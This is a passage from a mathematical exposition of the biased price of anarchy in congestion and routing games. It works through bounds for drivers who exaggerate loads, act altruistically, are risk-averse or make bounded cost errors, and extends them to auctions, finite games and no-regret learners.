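At α = 2 this is the true social cost, which is why doubling the load is ideal on every affine network. Now take two factors α₁ < α₂ ≤ 2 and write A₁, B₁ and A₂, B₂ for the sums at their equilibria. The larger factor gives A more weight, so A₂ ≤ A₁. Since the second equilibrium minimizes its own weighted sum,

(α₂/2)A₂ + B₂ ≤ (α₂/2)A₁ + B₁.

Adding (1 − α₂/2)A₂ on the left and (1 − α₂/2)A₁ on the right preserves the inequality and gives A₂ + B₂ ≤ A₁ + B₁. The true cost therefore never rises as α increases to 2. The same argument in reverse shows that it never falls as α increases beyond 2.

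A factor above 2 is worse than accurate perception on some networks but not on others. On Pigou's roads, every factor above 1 is better, because the true cost, 1 − 1/α + 1/α², is then below the cost of 1 under accurate perception. Sekar and colleagues give another two-road example, in which unbiased drivers have a total cost of 1 and threefold exaggeration raises it to about 1.09. They describe such cases as apparently isolated.

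The general bound is loose for large exaggeration factors α because it keeps λ̂ = 1 for every α. At α = 3 it gives 4/3, while setting μ̂ = 0 gives 9/8. The general bound grows without limit as α approaches 4.

Sekar and colleagues also simulated drivers who choose between cheap but congested street parking and a more expensive garage. About 80% of them parked on the street when they perceived congestion accurately, compared with 51% in the optimum. The more they exaggerated congestion, the more of them used the garage, and at a factor of about 2 the split was optimal. Larger factors sent too many drivers to the garage, but the outcome was still better than under accurate perception. Only the drivers looking for parking were biased, and they shared roads with unbiased through traffic, so the simulation suggests that the pattern can hold outside the theorem's setting.

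The planner has limited influence over this kind of bias. As Meir and Parkes point out, the level of uncertainty reflects what agents believe, so the planner cannot simply set it to 2.

### Altruism on steeper roads

With steeper costs, selfish routing can be arbitrarily inefficient, but Chen and Kempe proved that a shared altruism level β keeps the ratio at or below 1/β on any network. Biased smoothness gives a short proof when the cost c(x) never falls as the load x grows and the total cost c(x)x is convex.

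The altruist's perceived cost is a weighted average of the selfish cost c(x) and the ideal cost c(x) + xc′(x). The left side of the biased smoothness inequality is therefore the same average of two straight lines. The selfish line has the value c(x)x′. This is at most c(x)x when x′ ≤ x and at most c(x′)x′ otherwise, so it never exceeds the sum of the two. The ideal line is the one that marginal-cost tolls produce, which is at most c(x′)x′. The average is then at most

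(1 − β)(c(x)x + c(x′)x′) + βc(x′)x′ = c(x′)x′ + (1 − β)c(x)x.

The constants are (1, 1 − β), which give a bound of 1/β. If drivers give others' delay half the weight of their own (β = 1/2), the cost is at most twice the optimum, however steeply delay rises with traffic.

This guarantee relies on large traffic. Chen and colleagues show that in finite games with linear costs, the worst case gets worse as altruism grows. Brown (2020) finds in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* that even in large traffic, a mix of altruistic and selfish traffic can lead to a higher cost than selfish traffic alone.

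For polynomial costs we can do much better than 1/β. On a road with cost ax^d, the inequality becomes, after division by a,

(1 + dβ)x^d x′ − dβx^(d+1) ≤ λ̂x′^(d+1) + μ̂x^(d+1).

For fixed x and λ̂, the tightest case is the x′ at which (1 + dβ)x^d = λ̂(d + 1)x′^d. Inserting this x′ gives the smallest μ̂. As in the affine case, λ̂ = 1 is best for β ≤ 1 and μ̂ = 0 for β ≥ 1. Meir and Parkes obtain

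BPoA ≤ 1/(1 + dβ − d((1 + dβ)/(1 + d))^((d+1)/d)) for 0 ≤ β ≤ 1,

BPoA ≤ (1 + dβ)^(d+1)/(β^d (d + 1)^(d+1)) for β ≥ 1.

These bounds hold for all polynomials of degree at most d with non-negative coefficients, because lower-degree terms satisfy the same constants. Setting d = 1 recovers the affine formulas.

The case d = 4 is a natural example, since Sekar and colleagues note that a function of the form ax⁴ + b can model travel time on a road. With selfish drivers, the worst case is about 2.15. It drops to 1.13 with β = 0.5 and to 1.18 with β = 2. Drivers would have to give a marginal-cost toll more than five times its intended weight before the worst case became as bad as with no toll. On affine roads, this happens at three times.

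The tight examples again have two roads, which cost 1 and x^d/(1 + dβ) when β ≤ 1. The bias multiplies the second road's true cost by 1 + dβ, so its perceived cost is x^d and everyone takes it. (Meir and Parkes print a different expression here in their tightness proof, but their ratio is correct.) With d = 4 and β = 0.5, this road costs x⁴/3, and the true total is 1/3. In the optimum, about 88% of the drivers use it and the total is about 0.296, so the ratio is 1.13.

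For β ≥ 1 the second road costs ax^d, with a = β^d(d + 1)^d/(1 + dβ)^(d+1). With d = 4 and β = 2, a is about 0.169. The total cost is lowest when everyone uses this road, and it then equals a. Biased drivers perceive nine times the road's true cost, so a tenth of them take the other road. This raises the total to 0.2, which is 1.18 times the optimum.

### Why exaggeration and altruism part ways

For terms above degree one, exaggerating the load no longer has the same effect as altruism. Exaggeration multiplies a term ax^d by α^d, while altruism multiplies it by 1 + dβ. The ideal multiplier is d + 1. Doubling the load multiplies x by 2, x² by 4 and x⁴ by 16, but the ideal multipliers are 2, 3 and 5, so doubling is right only for the linear term.

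If all costs have the form ax^d + b with the same d, we can still use the polynomial formulas by choosing β so that 1 + dβ = α^d. For d = 4 this gives the following worst cases, where the entry for α = 0.5 again uses the extension to negative β:

| α | Roads costing ax + b | Roads costing ax⁴ + b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.286 | 21.84 |
| 1 | 1.333 | 2.151 |
| 1.5 | 1.067 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.697 |
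| 3 | 1.125 | 6.974 |

Misjudging the load in either direction does far more harm on the steeper roads. Meir and Parkes state that the worst case grows roughly like a power of α, with an exponent proportional to the degree. Underestimation is again the worse error. If drivers perceive half the load on a road costing 16x⁴, its perceived cost is x⁴, so all of them choose it over a road costing 1. Each driver then incurs a cost of 16, compared with an average of about 0.73 under an optimal split.

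This is consistent with the conclusion of Sekar and colleagues that overestimation helps over a wider range as the degree grows, because they consider drivers who overestimate the cost of congestion rather than the number of cars. Their parameter r multiplies the part of the cost that depends on traffic, so drivers perceive rax^d + b. They prove that, on any network of such roads, a shared r between 1 and d + 1 never raises the true cost, and this range widens with d. But a driver who exaggerates the load by a factor of α has r = α^d, so the theorem covers her only up to α = (d + 1)^(1/d). This limit is 2 for linear costs, about 1.73 for quadratic costs and about 1.50 for degree four, and it approaches 1 as the degree grows.

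When costs rise more steeply on some roads than on others, no single exaggeration factor is ideal for all of them. Suppose that one unit of traffic chooses between roads costing x and x⁴. Drivers who perceive loads accurately put about 28% of the traffic on the linear road, for a total cost of 0.276. The optimum puts about 38% there and costs 0.236. Drivers who perceive twice the actual loads see costs of 2x and 16x⁴, which are equal when half the traffic is on each road. The total cost is then 0.281, slightly worse than with accurate perception. A marginal-cost toll would produce the optimum if drivers gave it its intended weight, because it would raise the perceived costs to 2x and 5x⁴, the right increase for each road.

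## Risk aversion and bounded errors about cost

The formulas for altruism, tolls and exaggerated congestion required knowing exactly how drivers misperceive each road. Often we know only how large the misperception can be. For example, a risk-averse driver adds a safety margin for unreliable roads, and the margin differs from road to road. We can still bound the BPoA using only a limit on the misperception.

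### Drivers who dislike variance

In the model of Nikolova and Stier-Moses, the travel time on each road is random and c(x) is its average at load x. A driver minimizes the average of her travel time plus γ times its variance, where γ measures her risk aversion. Suppose a road takes 20 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. Its variance is 16, so a driver with γ = 0.25 treats it as a 24-minute road. The variances of independent delays add along a route, so each road has its own perceived cost, as the biased smoothness proof requires.

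Without a limit on the variance, the damage has no limit either. We therefore assume that the variance on each road is at most τ times the average, which gives

c(x) ≤ ĉ(x) ≤ (1 + γτ)c(x).

Nikolova and Stier-Moses consider such a limit realistic for road traffic, partly because delays vary less as a road approaches standstill.

To find the constants, write s = 1 + γτ and let c be (λ, μ)-smooth. There are two cases:

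- If x′ ≤ x, the factor x′ − x is zero or negative, so replacing ĉ(x) with the smaller c(x) cannot lower the left side of the biased smoothness inequality. The left side is therefore at most c(x)x′, and ordinary smoothness bounds this by λc(x′)x′ + μc(x)x.
- If x′ > x, we replace ĉ(x) with the larger sc(x) and get at most sc(x)x′ − (s − 1)c(x)x. By ordinary smoothness, this is at most sλc(x′)x′ + (μ − (s − 1)(1 − μ))c(x)x, and the last coefficient is no larger than μ.

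The constants (sλ, μ) cover both cases. With λ = 1, this is the result of Meir and Parkes:

BPoA ≤ (1 + γτ)/(1 − μ).

For affine costs the bound is 4(1 + γτ)/3, which is 2 when γτ = 0.5. A variant of Pigou's example comes close to this bound. The wide road has mean cost 1 and variance τ, and the narrow road costs 1.5x with no variance, where x is the fraction of drivers on it. Risk-averse drivers perceive the wide road's cost as 1 + γτ = 1.5, so they all take the narrow road, at a true cost of 1.5. In the optimum, a third of the drivers take the narrow road and the average cost is 0.833, so the ratio is 1.8.

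In *The Impact of Worst-Case Deviations in Non-Atomic Network Routing Games*, Kleer and Schäfer close this gap. Their improvement comes from the case x′ > x, which does not need smoothness. Costs never fall as the load rises, so sc(x)x′ is at most sc(x′)x′. The constant λ̂ = s is then available in the case x′ ≤ x too, where it allows a smaller μ̂. For affine costs μ̂ = 1/(4s) is enough, because xx′ ≤ sx′² + x²/(4s). The bound becomes

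BPoA ≤ 4s²/(4s − 1),

which is 1.8 for s = 1.5. The two roads above, with a narrow road costing sx, reach it for every s.

Risk aversion can also lower the true cost. In Pigou's original example, if only the narrow road has variance, equal to τx, and γτ = 1, drivers perceive that road's cost as 2x and split optimally.

### Comparing risk-averse with unbiased traffic

Part of the ratio of 1.8 comes from selfishness. In the same example, unbiased drivers put two thirds of the traffic on the narrow road, and everyone has a cost of 1. Risk aversion alone therefore raises the cost by a factor of 1.5. The price of risk aversion is the largest such factor over a class of games, and Nikolova and Stier-Moses bound it by

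1 + γτη,

where η depends on the layout of the network. The bound holds for any non-decreasing cost functions but requires all drivers to share one origin and one destination.

The proof compares the two equilibria road by road. Call a road *forward* if it carries at least as much traffic at the unbiased equilibrium as at the risk-averse one, and *backward* if it carries less. Some chain of roads always leads from the origin to the destination along forward roads in their proper direction and backward roads in reverse. With total traffic scaled to one unit, the argument has three steps:

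1. The equilibrium conditions for risk-averse drivers imply that their social cost is at most 1 + γτ times the cost of the chain's forward roads minus the cost of its backward roads, at risk-averse loads.
2. Switching to unbiased loads cannot lower this expression, because forward roads become at least as expensive and backward roads become no more expensive.
3. The cost of the forward roads minus that of the backward roads, at unbiased loads, is at most the unbiased social cost.

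The excess over the unbiased social cost is γτ times the cost of the forward roads. These roads form at most η separate stretches, and each stretch lies on a route that unbiased drivers use, so it costs no more than a whole unbiased trip. The social cost is therefore at most 1 + γτη times the unbiased social cost. The chain visits each junction at most once, so in a network with n junctions (including the origin and destination), η is at most (n − 1)/2, rounded up.

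In a *series-parallel* network, which consists of pieces joined end to end or side by side, η is 1, so the bound is 1 + γτ, which the two-road example reaches. The Braess network is not series-parallel and has η = 2. Kleer and Schäfer's construction shows how the damage doubles there. The roads from s to b, from a to t and from a to b each cost 1. The roads from s to a and from b to t are free up to a load of 1/2, and then their cost rises linearly to γτ at a load of 1. The roads from s to b and from a to t have variance τ, and the others have none.

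Unbiased drivers can split evenly between the two outer routes, at a cost of 1 each. Risk-averse drivers perceive a cost of 1 + γτ on each of the two roads with variance. They can avoid both by taking the route through a and b, but if they all do, they crowd two reliable roads and each has a true cost of 1 + 2γτ. An outer route also appears to cost 1 + 2γτ, so nobody switches.

The damage can keep growing with the size of the network. *Asymptotically tight bounds for inefficiency in risk-averse selfish routing* gives networks that attain the bound when the number of junctions is a power of two, and Kleer and Schäfer do so for every number of junctions.

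### When each bound is stronger

The unbiased equilibrium costs at least as much as the optimum, so the smoothness bound on the BPoA also bounds the price of risk aversion. But the smoothness bound includes the cost of selfishness, so with affine costs it falls only to 4/3 as γτ approaches zero, while the network bound falls to 1. On series-parallel networks, the network bound on the effect of risk aversion is always tighter. With affine costs and η = 2, it is tighter when γτ is below about 0.31, and with η = 10 only when γτ is below about 0.04.

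The network bound compares better when costs are steeper. In the Braess example, smoothness for all loads gives no bound, because roads with zero cost up to a threshold load are not (λ, μ)-smooth for any μ < 1. Kleer and Schäfer note that even on parallel roads, the BPoA can be unbounded while the ratio of the biased equilibrium's cost to the unbiased equilibrium's cost stays constant.

Multiplying the network bound by the price of anarchy gives a bound on the BPoA itself. If we know only that the price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 − μ), the product is (1 + γτη)/(1 − μ), which is never below the smoothness bound. The network bound therefore helps here only if we know that unbiased traffic on the particular network is close to optimal. The smoothness bound also holds for any number of origins and destinations. That number can greatly affect the comparison with unbiased traffic. Kleer and Schäfer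 construct networks with just two origin-destination pairs on which the damage relative to unbiased traffic grows exponentially with network size.

### Errors within known factors

Kleer and Schäfer generalize the price of risk aversion to the *deviation ratio*. This is also the cost at the biased equilibrium divided by the cost at the unbiased one, but the bias can be any error within fixed limits. Such errors may come from old maps, poor forecasts or a learned cost model. Suppose that drivers overestimate a road's cost by a factor of at most q₁ and underestimate it by a factor of at most q₂:

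c(x)/q₂ ≤ ĉ(x) ≤ q₁c(x).

The product q = q₁q₂ is the *error factor*. If costs can be off by a factor of 1.1 either way (10% for short), q is 1.21. For a single origin and destination, Kleer and Schäfer's bound on the deviation ratio simplifies to

1 + (q − 1)⌈(n − 1)/2⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. On a four-junction network such as Braess's, 10% errors can therefore raise the cost by at most 42%. If drivers have a common origin but several destinations, the bound multiplies the second term by the total traffic, measured in units of the smallest group's traffic. *On the Price of Satisficing in Network User Equilibria* (2019) applies this result to drivers who may underestimate travel times but never overestimate them, so that q is simply the underestimation factor.

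These general bounds are useful partly because the worst error for a given network is hard to compute. Kleer and Schäfer prove that the problem is NP-hard even with linear costs and a single origin and destination.

For a shared error, the smoothness bound follows almost immediately from the argument for risk aversion. Multiplying all perceived costs by q₂ leaves the equilibria unchanged and puts the perceived cost of each road between c(x) and qc(x). The risk-aversion proof then applies with s = q, and gives

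BPoA ≤ qλ/(1 − μ).

For affine costs this is 4q/3, or 1.61 with 10% errors. The rescaling shortcut is an original derivation. Meir and Parkes prove the same bound directly, with the constants q₁λ and 1 − (1 − μ)/q₂. The statement of their Proposition 6.2 and its proof disagree about which of the two error factors is for underestimation and which is for overestimation. The constants are correct with the proof's labels, and the swap does not affect the bound, which depends only on the product of the two factors.

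Rescaling also works with Kleer and Schäfer's sharper bound, which becomes 4q²/(4q − 1) for affine costs, or 1.53 with 10% errors. Two roads with true costs 1 and 1.21x attain this bound if drivers perceive the costs as 1.1 and 1.1x. Everyone then takes the second road, at a true cost of 1.21, while the optimum costs 0.793. For roads costing ax⁴ + b, the same method shows that 10% errors raise the worst-case ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost from 2.15 to 2.47.

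The sharper affine formula matches the one for drivers who underestimate the load by a factor of q. So on affine roads, no shared error with error factor q has a higher worst case than uniformly underestimating congestion. This comparison is also original.

The error factor q applies to cost, not load. On a road costing ax⁴, if the load can be off by 10% in either direction, q is 1.1⁸, or about 2.14.

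### Treating the outcome as an approximate equilibrium

Another method discards the perceived game after a single step. Suppose that a driver takes route P at equilibrium and would take P′ in the optimum. The true cost of P is at most q₂ times its perceived cost, which is no higher than that of P′, and the perceived cost of P′ is at most q₁ times its true cost. Therefore

true cost of P ≤ q · true cost of P′.

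The traffic is thus an *approximate equilibrium* of the true game: no driver could reduce her cost by more than a factor of q by switching. Adding up over all drivers and applying ordinary smoothness gives

SC(f) ≤ q Σ c_e(f_e)f*_e ≤ q(λ·OPT + μ·SC(f)),

so that BPoA ≤ qλ/(1 − qμ), provided that qμ < 1. With the affine constants (1, 1/4), this is 4q/(4 − q), as in Kleer and Schäfer, or 1.73 with 10% errors.

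When q > 2, we can choose better constants. Affine costs are (λ, 1/(4λ))-smooth for every λ ≥ 1, and λ = q/2 gives the lowest bound, q². Kleer and Schäfer also point out that bounds by Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis (2011) on approximate equilibria with polynomial costs apply to biased drivers in this way.

| Error factor q | Shared error: simple bound | Shared error: exact worst case | Errors may differ between drivers |
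|---|---|---|---|
| 1.21 | 1.613 | 1.525 | 1.735 |
| 1.5 | 2.000 | 1.800 | 2.400 |
| 2 | 2.667 | 2.286 | 4.000 |
| 4 | 5.333 | 4.267 | 16.000 |

The approximate-equilibrium method is weaker when both routes use the same misjudged road, because it ignores the overlap. Suppose every trip begins on an access road that costs 1, followed by a choice between the roads costing 1 and 1.21x. Drivers misjudge the access road equally on both routes, so this error does not affect their choice. Everyone takes the second road and incurs a cost of 2.21, when the other route would cost 2. The approximate-equilibrium condition would allow a driver's cost to reach 2.42, as if she could underestimate the access road on one route and overestimate it on the other.

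But this kind of inconsistency can arise between drivers who make different errors. In an original example, three groups of drivers, each with one unit of traffic, use three roads, and each road's cost equals its load. Each group can take its own road or the other two in succession. If every group takes the other two, each road has a load of 2, so each trip costs 4, although a driver's own road would cost only 2.

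Now suppose each group overestimates the cost of its own road by a factor of √2 and underestimates the cost of the others by the same factor, so q = 2. Both options appear to cost about 2.83, and nobody switches. In the optimum everyone takes their own group's road at a cost of 1, so the ratio is 4. This matches the approximate-equilibrium bound and is well above 2.286, the largest ratio that a shared error with q = 2 can cause.

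Meir and Parkes instead handle differing errors by converting true costs to perceived costs and back, and using a known price of anarchy bound for games in which each type of player has its own costs. If the perceived costs are polynomials of degree at most d, this gives a bound of (d + 1)q^(d+1). In the affine case the bound is 2q², or 2.93 with 10% errors, and the approximate-equilibrium bound is lower for every q.

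The method also applies to drivers who add γ times the standard deviation of the whole trip to its average. Their perceived costs do not split into costs of individual roads, but the argument uses only the costs of whole routes. If the standard deviation on each road is at most ρ times the average, the same limit holds for whole trips, so q = 1 + γρ. With γρ = 0.2 and affine costs, the bound is 1.71 on any network. Nikolova and Stier-Moses prove their bounds for these drivers only on series-parallel and Braess networks, because their general proof adds up costs road by road.

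### Auctions with risk-averse bidders

Smoothness also gives welfare guarantees for auctions, and the effect of risk aversion on these guarantees depends heavily on the payment rule. *Price of Anarchy for Mechanisms with Risk-Averse Agents* (Kesselheim and Kodric, 2018) compares three auctions that sell an item to the highest bidder. In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, in a second-price auction she pays the second-highest bid, and in an all-pay auction every bidder pays her own bid.

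A risk-neutral bidder's utility is her value for what she gets minus what she pays. Kesselheim and Kodric apply a concave function to this difference, so that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. They scale the function so that a bidder who values an item at v has utility v if she gets it for free and 0 if she pays v. At prices in between, her utility is at least as high as a risk-neutral bidder's.

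This property preserves many guarantees. A smoothness proof for an auction compares each bidder's equilibrium bid with an alternative bid that she does not prefer. If the alternative can never lead to a loss, risk aversion does not make it less attractive, and the proof still works. The price of anarchy at most doubles, because the highest possible welfare can be up to twice as high when measured in the new utilities. For first-price auctions, the bound rises from about 1.58 to 3.16. Second-price auctions also keep a constant guarantee if nobody bids more than her value.

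In an all-pay auction, every positive bid can lead to a loss. Kesselheim and Kodric construct an example with two bidders whose values are usually below 1 but can, very rarely, be as high as a large number M. A third bidder always values the item at ln(M/2)/3, which grows without limit as M grows. The other two bid high when their values are high, so no reasonable bid guarantees that the third bidder wins, and he is so averse to losses that he prefers not to take part. Expected welfare is then at most 4, however much he values the item, so the price of anarchy is unbounded. With risk-neutral bidders, the price of anarchy of an all-pay auction is at most 2.

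As with routing errors, the size of the distortion matters. In the example, the third bidder's weight on losses grows without limit as M does. Kesselheim and Kodric show that the price of anarchy can be bounded in terms of the slopes of the utility functions, so it stays bounded for any fixed weight.

They describe their model as incomparable with that of Meir and Parkes, because they include risk aversion in the measure of welfare instead of judging outcomes by true utilities. But they note that their results also hold if welfare is the sum of the bidders' values. The all-pay auction therefore fails by that measure too, because the item goes to someone who values it much less.

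Which auctions have a constant guarantee depends on how risk aversion is modeled. If bidders instead evaluate an uncertain outcome by its average utility minus γ times the standard deviation, first-price and all-pay auctions both have a constant guarantee. Second-price auctions can lose theirs when γ = 1 and bidders coordinate through a shared random signal.

This rule can make a bidder turn down a free lottery in which every prize is valuable. Suppose the lottery gives her an item worth 7 with probability 1/6 and an item worth 1 otherwise. The average value is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so with γ = 1 she prefers to receive nothing. Kesselheim and Kodric use a lottery of this kind to construct a mechanism without payments that is smooth for risk-neutral participants but has an unbounded price of anarchy for participants who follow this rule.

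## Small groups of players and players who learn

Most of the bounds so far concern large-traffic games. Biased smoothness also applies to finite games, and the proof covers players who keep learning and never reach an equilibrium. However, altruism can make the worst outcome of a finite game worse.

### An inequality for individual players

An outcome s consists of one strategy for each player. Write C_i(s) for player i's true cost, Ĉ_i(s) for her perceived cost and C(s) for the social cost, which is the sum of the true costs. If s* is another outcome, (s*_i, s_−i) is the outcome in which player i switches to her strategy in s* and everyone else sticks to s. A finite game is (λ̂, μ̂)-biased-smooth, with λ̂ ≥ 0 and μ̂ < 1, if for every pair of outcomes s and s*

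Σ_i [C_i(s) + Ĉ_i(s*_i, s_−i) − Ĉ_i(s)] ≤ λ̂C(s*) + μ̂C(s).

At an equilibrium of the perceived game, no player expects to gain by switching alone, so Ĉ_i(s*_i, s_−i) − Ĉ_i(s) is never negative. The left side of the smoothness inequality is therefore at least C(s). If s* is optimal, then C(s) ≤ λ̂·OPT + μ̂C(s), so the BPoA is at most λ̂/(1 − μ̂), as before.

The sum now runs over players instead of roads, so perceived costs don't have to split into costs of individual roads, and each player can have her own bias. If Ĉ_i = C_i, the left side becomes Σ_i C_i(s*_i, s_−i), as in Roughgarden's definition for unbiased players.

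For altruists, Ĉ_i = (1 − β_i)C_i + β_iC. Write C_−i = C − C_i for the cost of everyone except player i. Her term on the left side then simplifies to

C_i(s*_i, s_−i) + β_i[C_−i(s*_i, s_−i) − C_−i(s)].

This is her own cost after the switch, plus β_i times the harm the switch does to others. Summing it over all players gives the condition Chen and colleagues use to define smoothness for altruistic games.

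### Altruists who share an overpriced resource

In a cost-sharing game, each resource has a fixed cost, which its users split equally. If n players all use a resource that costs M when they could share another that costs 1, they pay a total of M instead of 1.

A player who moves to the cheap resource alone adds 1 to the total and saves nothing, because the others still have to pay M. Her perceived cost is (1 − β)M/n + βM if she stays and (1 − β) + β(M + 1) = 1 + βM if she moves. She therefore stays whenever

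M ≤ n/(1 − β).

With ten selfish players, the bad outcome is an equilibrium for M up to 10. The limit rises to 20 with β = 0.5 and to 100 with β = 0.9. Fully altruistic players stay however large M is. M is saved only when the last player leaves, so each player is right that her own move would raise the total.

No cost-sharing game has a worse ratio than n/(1 − β), as Chen and colleagues prove. When a player switches, the total rises by at most the cost of the resources she newly opens, and she pays for those in full. Therefore

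(1 − β)C_i(s*_i, s_−i) + β[C(s*_i, s_−i) − C(s)] ≤ C_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ nC_i(s*).

The last step holds because at most n players share any resource in s*. Player i's term in the smoothness inequality is the expression on the left plus βC_i(s). Summing over players gives the constants (n, β) and the bound n/(1 − β). If altruism levels differ, the highest one determines the bound.

Chen and colleagues compare this to local search. At full altruism, an equilibrium is an outcome that no single player can improve, but it can still be far from the best outcome. In the large-traffic networks of the earlier sections, however, full altruism produces the optimum when the total cost on each road is convex, because small shifts of traffic then lower the total until it reaches its minimum.

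Having many players is not enough to remove the trap. In the cost-sharing example, the ratio grows with n because the cost per user falls as more players join. The total cost of a resource jumps to M with the first user and stays there, so it is not convex.

### Altruism in small congestion games

Congestion games have costs that rise with the load, so altruism might seem more likely to help. For affine costs and a shared altruism level β, the worst-case ratio is instead

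(5 + 4β)/(2 + β),

which rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for fully altruistic ones. Caragiannis and colleagues first proved this bound for pure equilibria, in which no player randomizes. Chen and colleagues point out that the proof is implicitly a smoothness argument and therefore covers learners too.

A game with three fully altruistic players reaches the ratio of 3. Each player has a main resource that costs 2x and a side resource that costs x, where x is the number of players using it. She can use her own two resources or take a detour that uses both other players' main resources and one of their side resources. Each side resource lies on exactly one detour.

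If everyone uses her own resources, each player's cost is 2 + 1 = 3, for a total of 9. If everyone takes the detour, each main resource has two users and each side resource has one, so each player's cost is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, for a total of 27. A player who then returned to her own resources would have a cost of 6 + 2 = 8. Her cost would fall by 1, but the other two players' combined cost would rise by 1, leaving the total at 27. A selfish player would therefore switch, while a full altruist has no reason to. If two players returned together, the total would fall to 21, and if all three did, it would fall to 9.

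The smoothness inequality also shows where finite games differ from large traffic. Take a resource whose cost equals its load, with x users in s and y users in s*. A player who joins it pays x + 1 and raises the cost of x others by 1 each. A player who leaves it relieves only x − 1 others. The resource therefore contributes at most

y[(1 + β)x + 1] − βx(x − 1)

to the left side. Chen and colleagues show that for whole numbers this never exceeds (5 + 4β)y²/3 + (1 − β)x²/3, and that every affine game reduces to this case. These constants give the bound above.

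In the large-traffic inequality, the corresponding expression is (1 + β)xy − βx². The finite version is larger by y + βx. The term y, which is present even when players are selfish, reflects the congestion that a player adds for herself, while βx appears only with altruism. Both are small compared with the quadratic terms when loads are large, but with x = 2 and y = 1 at full altruism (β = 1), they raise the expression from 0 to 3.

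Unequal altruism gives a weaker guarantee. If β_max and β_min are the highest and lowest levels among the players, the bound of Chen and colleagues is

(5 + 2β_max + 2β_min)/(2 − β_max + 2β_min).

The bound equals 7 when some players are fully altruistic and others are selfish. The proof that the bound is tight covers only groups in which every player has the same level of altruism, so it doesn't show that a mixed group can reach 7.

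### Games in which altruism is harmless or helpful

Altruism does not change the worst case in *valid utility games*. In these games, players choose, for example, which locations to serve, and welfare depends only on which locations someone serves. Each additional location adds less welfare the more are already served, and a player's payoff is at least her contribution to welfare. The optimal welfare is at most twice the equilibrium welfare at every level of altruism, even if the level differs between players. The proof for selfish players uses only the fact that a player's payoff after a switch is at least her contribution, and the altruistic terms satisfy the same condition.

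A small example from Chen and colleagues reaches the factor of 2. Two sites, A and B, are each worth 1. Player 1 serves either site and always earns 1. Player 2 serves A or stays out, and earns 1 only if she serves A while player 1 serves B. If player 1 serves A and player 2 stays out, welfare is 1, and neither player can raise welfare or her own payoff by switching alone. If both switched, welfare would be 2.

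Altruism does help when every player chooses exactly one resource from the same list. With affine costs, Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the worst pure equilibrium costs 4/(3 + β) times the optimum, a ratio that falls from 4/3 to 1 as β rises from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues bound the ratio by (4 − 2a)/(3 − a) when a fraction a of the players is fully altruistic and the rest are selfish. This bound is 1.2 when the two groups are equally large. Full altruism leads to the optimum here because moving one player at a time is enough to reach it.

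These two bounds fail when players randomize. Suppose m players each choose one of m resources uniformly at random, and each resource's cost equals its load. The expected total is 2m − 1, and the optimum is m. No player can lower her expected cost or the expected total by choosing differently, so this is an equilibrium at every level of altruism. The ratio of its expected total to the optimum approaches 2 as m grows. A smoothness proof automatically covers randomized play, so no such proof can give a bound below 2 for these games.

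The best equilibrium, unlike the worst, has a bound that improves with altruism in both congestion and cost-sharing games. In an affine congestion game with a shared β, any switch changes the player's perceived cost by exactly as much as it changes the function

(1 − β)Φ + βC,

where Φ is the corresponding function for selfish players. An outcome that minimizes this function is therefore an equilibrium. If costs equal loads, Φ is the sum of x(x + 1)/2 over all resources, so the function always lies between (1 + β)C/2 and C. Its minimum then costs at most 2/(1 + β) times the optimum. For cost sharing, the same method gives (1 − β)H_n + β, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

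| Game | Equilibrium | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine congestion | Worst | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Affine congestion | Best | 2 | 1.333 | 1 |
| Cost sharing, 10 players | Worst | 10 | 20 | No limit |
| Cost sharing, 10 players | Best | 2.93 | 1.96 | 1 |
| Valid utility | Worst | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One resource each, affine | Worst pure | 1.333 | 1.143 | 1 |

The values for the best equilibrium are upper bounds. Altruism makes good outcomes stable but can also make bad ones stable, so its effect may depend on where the players start.

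### Correlated play and learning

Players may coordinate through a shared signal or a common history instead of choosing independently. A *coarse correlated equilibrium* is a probability distribution over outcomes under which no player can lower her expected perceived cost by committing in advance to one fixed strategy.

Roughgarden illustrates this with four players and six resources, numbered 0 to 5, whose costs equal their loads. A random draw selects either the even or the odd resources, then puts two players on one of the three selected resources and one player on each of the other two. Each player's expected cost is 1.5. If a player always used the same resource instead, an average of 0.5 other players would be there, so her expected cost would still be 1.5. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. However, a player who knew her assigned resource could reduce her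 expected cost to 1 by moving to the next one, which is always empty.

The smoothness proof carries over because the inequality holds for every outcome, not only for equilibria. We can therefore average it over the distribution. The perceived gains from switching to s*_i are still not positive on average, so

E[C(s)] ≤ λ̂·OPT + μ̂E[C(s)],

and the bound is again λ̂/(1 − μ̂).

For learners, we average over time. Suppose that the players produce outcomes s¹, …, s^T in T rounds. Player i's average regret R_i is her average perceived cost minus what the best fixed strategy would have cost her on average, in perceived terms, against the same play by the others. In each round t, the smoothness inequality gives

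(1 − μ̂)C(s^t) ≤ λ̂·OPT + Σ_i [Ĉ_i(s^t) − Ĉ_i(s*_i, s^t_−i)].

The average of the last sum is at most R_1 + … + R_n, because the best fixed strategy does at least as well as s*_i. Averaging over all rounds and dividing by 1 − μ̂ yields

average social cost ≤ λ̂/(1 − μ̂) · OPT + (R_1 + … + R_n)/(1 − μ̂).

For no-regret learners, the last term goes to zero over time. Chen and colleagues prove this for altruists, following Roughgarden's proof for selfish players. The learners can use any no-regret algorithm, and their play does not have to converge. The result is useful for biased players because a bias can leave a game without a pure equilibrium.

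In affine congestion games with selfish players, μ = 1/3, so the error term is 1.5 times the total regret. If ten players each have an average regret of 0.1, the social cost can exceed 2.5 times the optimum by at most 1.5. Standard algorithms guarantee that average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so halving this error takes four times as many rounds. In cost-sharing games with β = 0.9, the error term is ten times the total regret.

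The regret in this formula must be regret in perceived cost. Suppose ten players with β = 0.9 share the resource that costs 100 in every round. Each has a true cost of 10 and could reduce it to 1 by moving alone, so her average regret in true cost is 9. Her regret in perceived cost is zero, so she has no reason to move. If each player's learning algorithm instead received only her own true cost as feedback and achieved no regret in it, the ordinary bound for selfish players would apply, whatever the players' preferences. An altruistic learner needs to know how her alternatives would have affected everyone.

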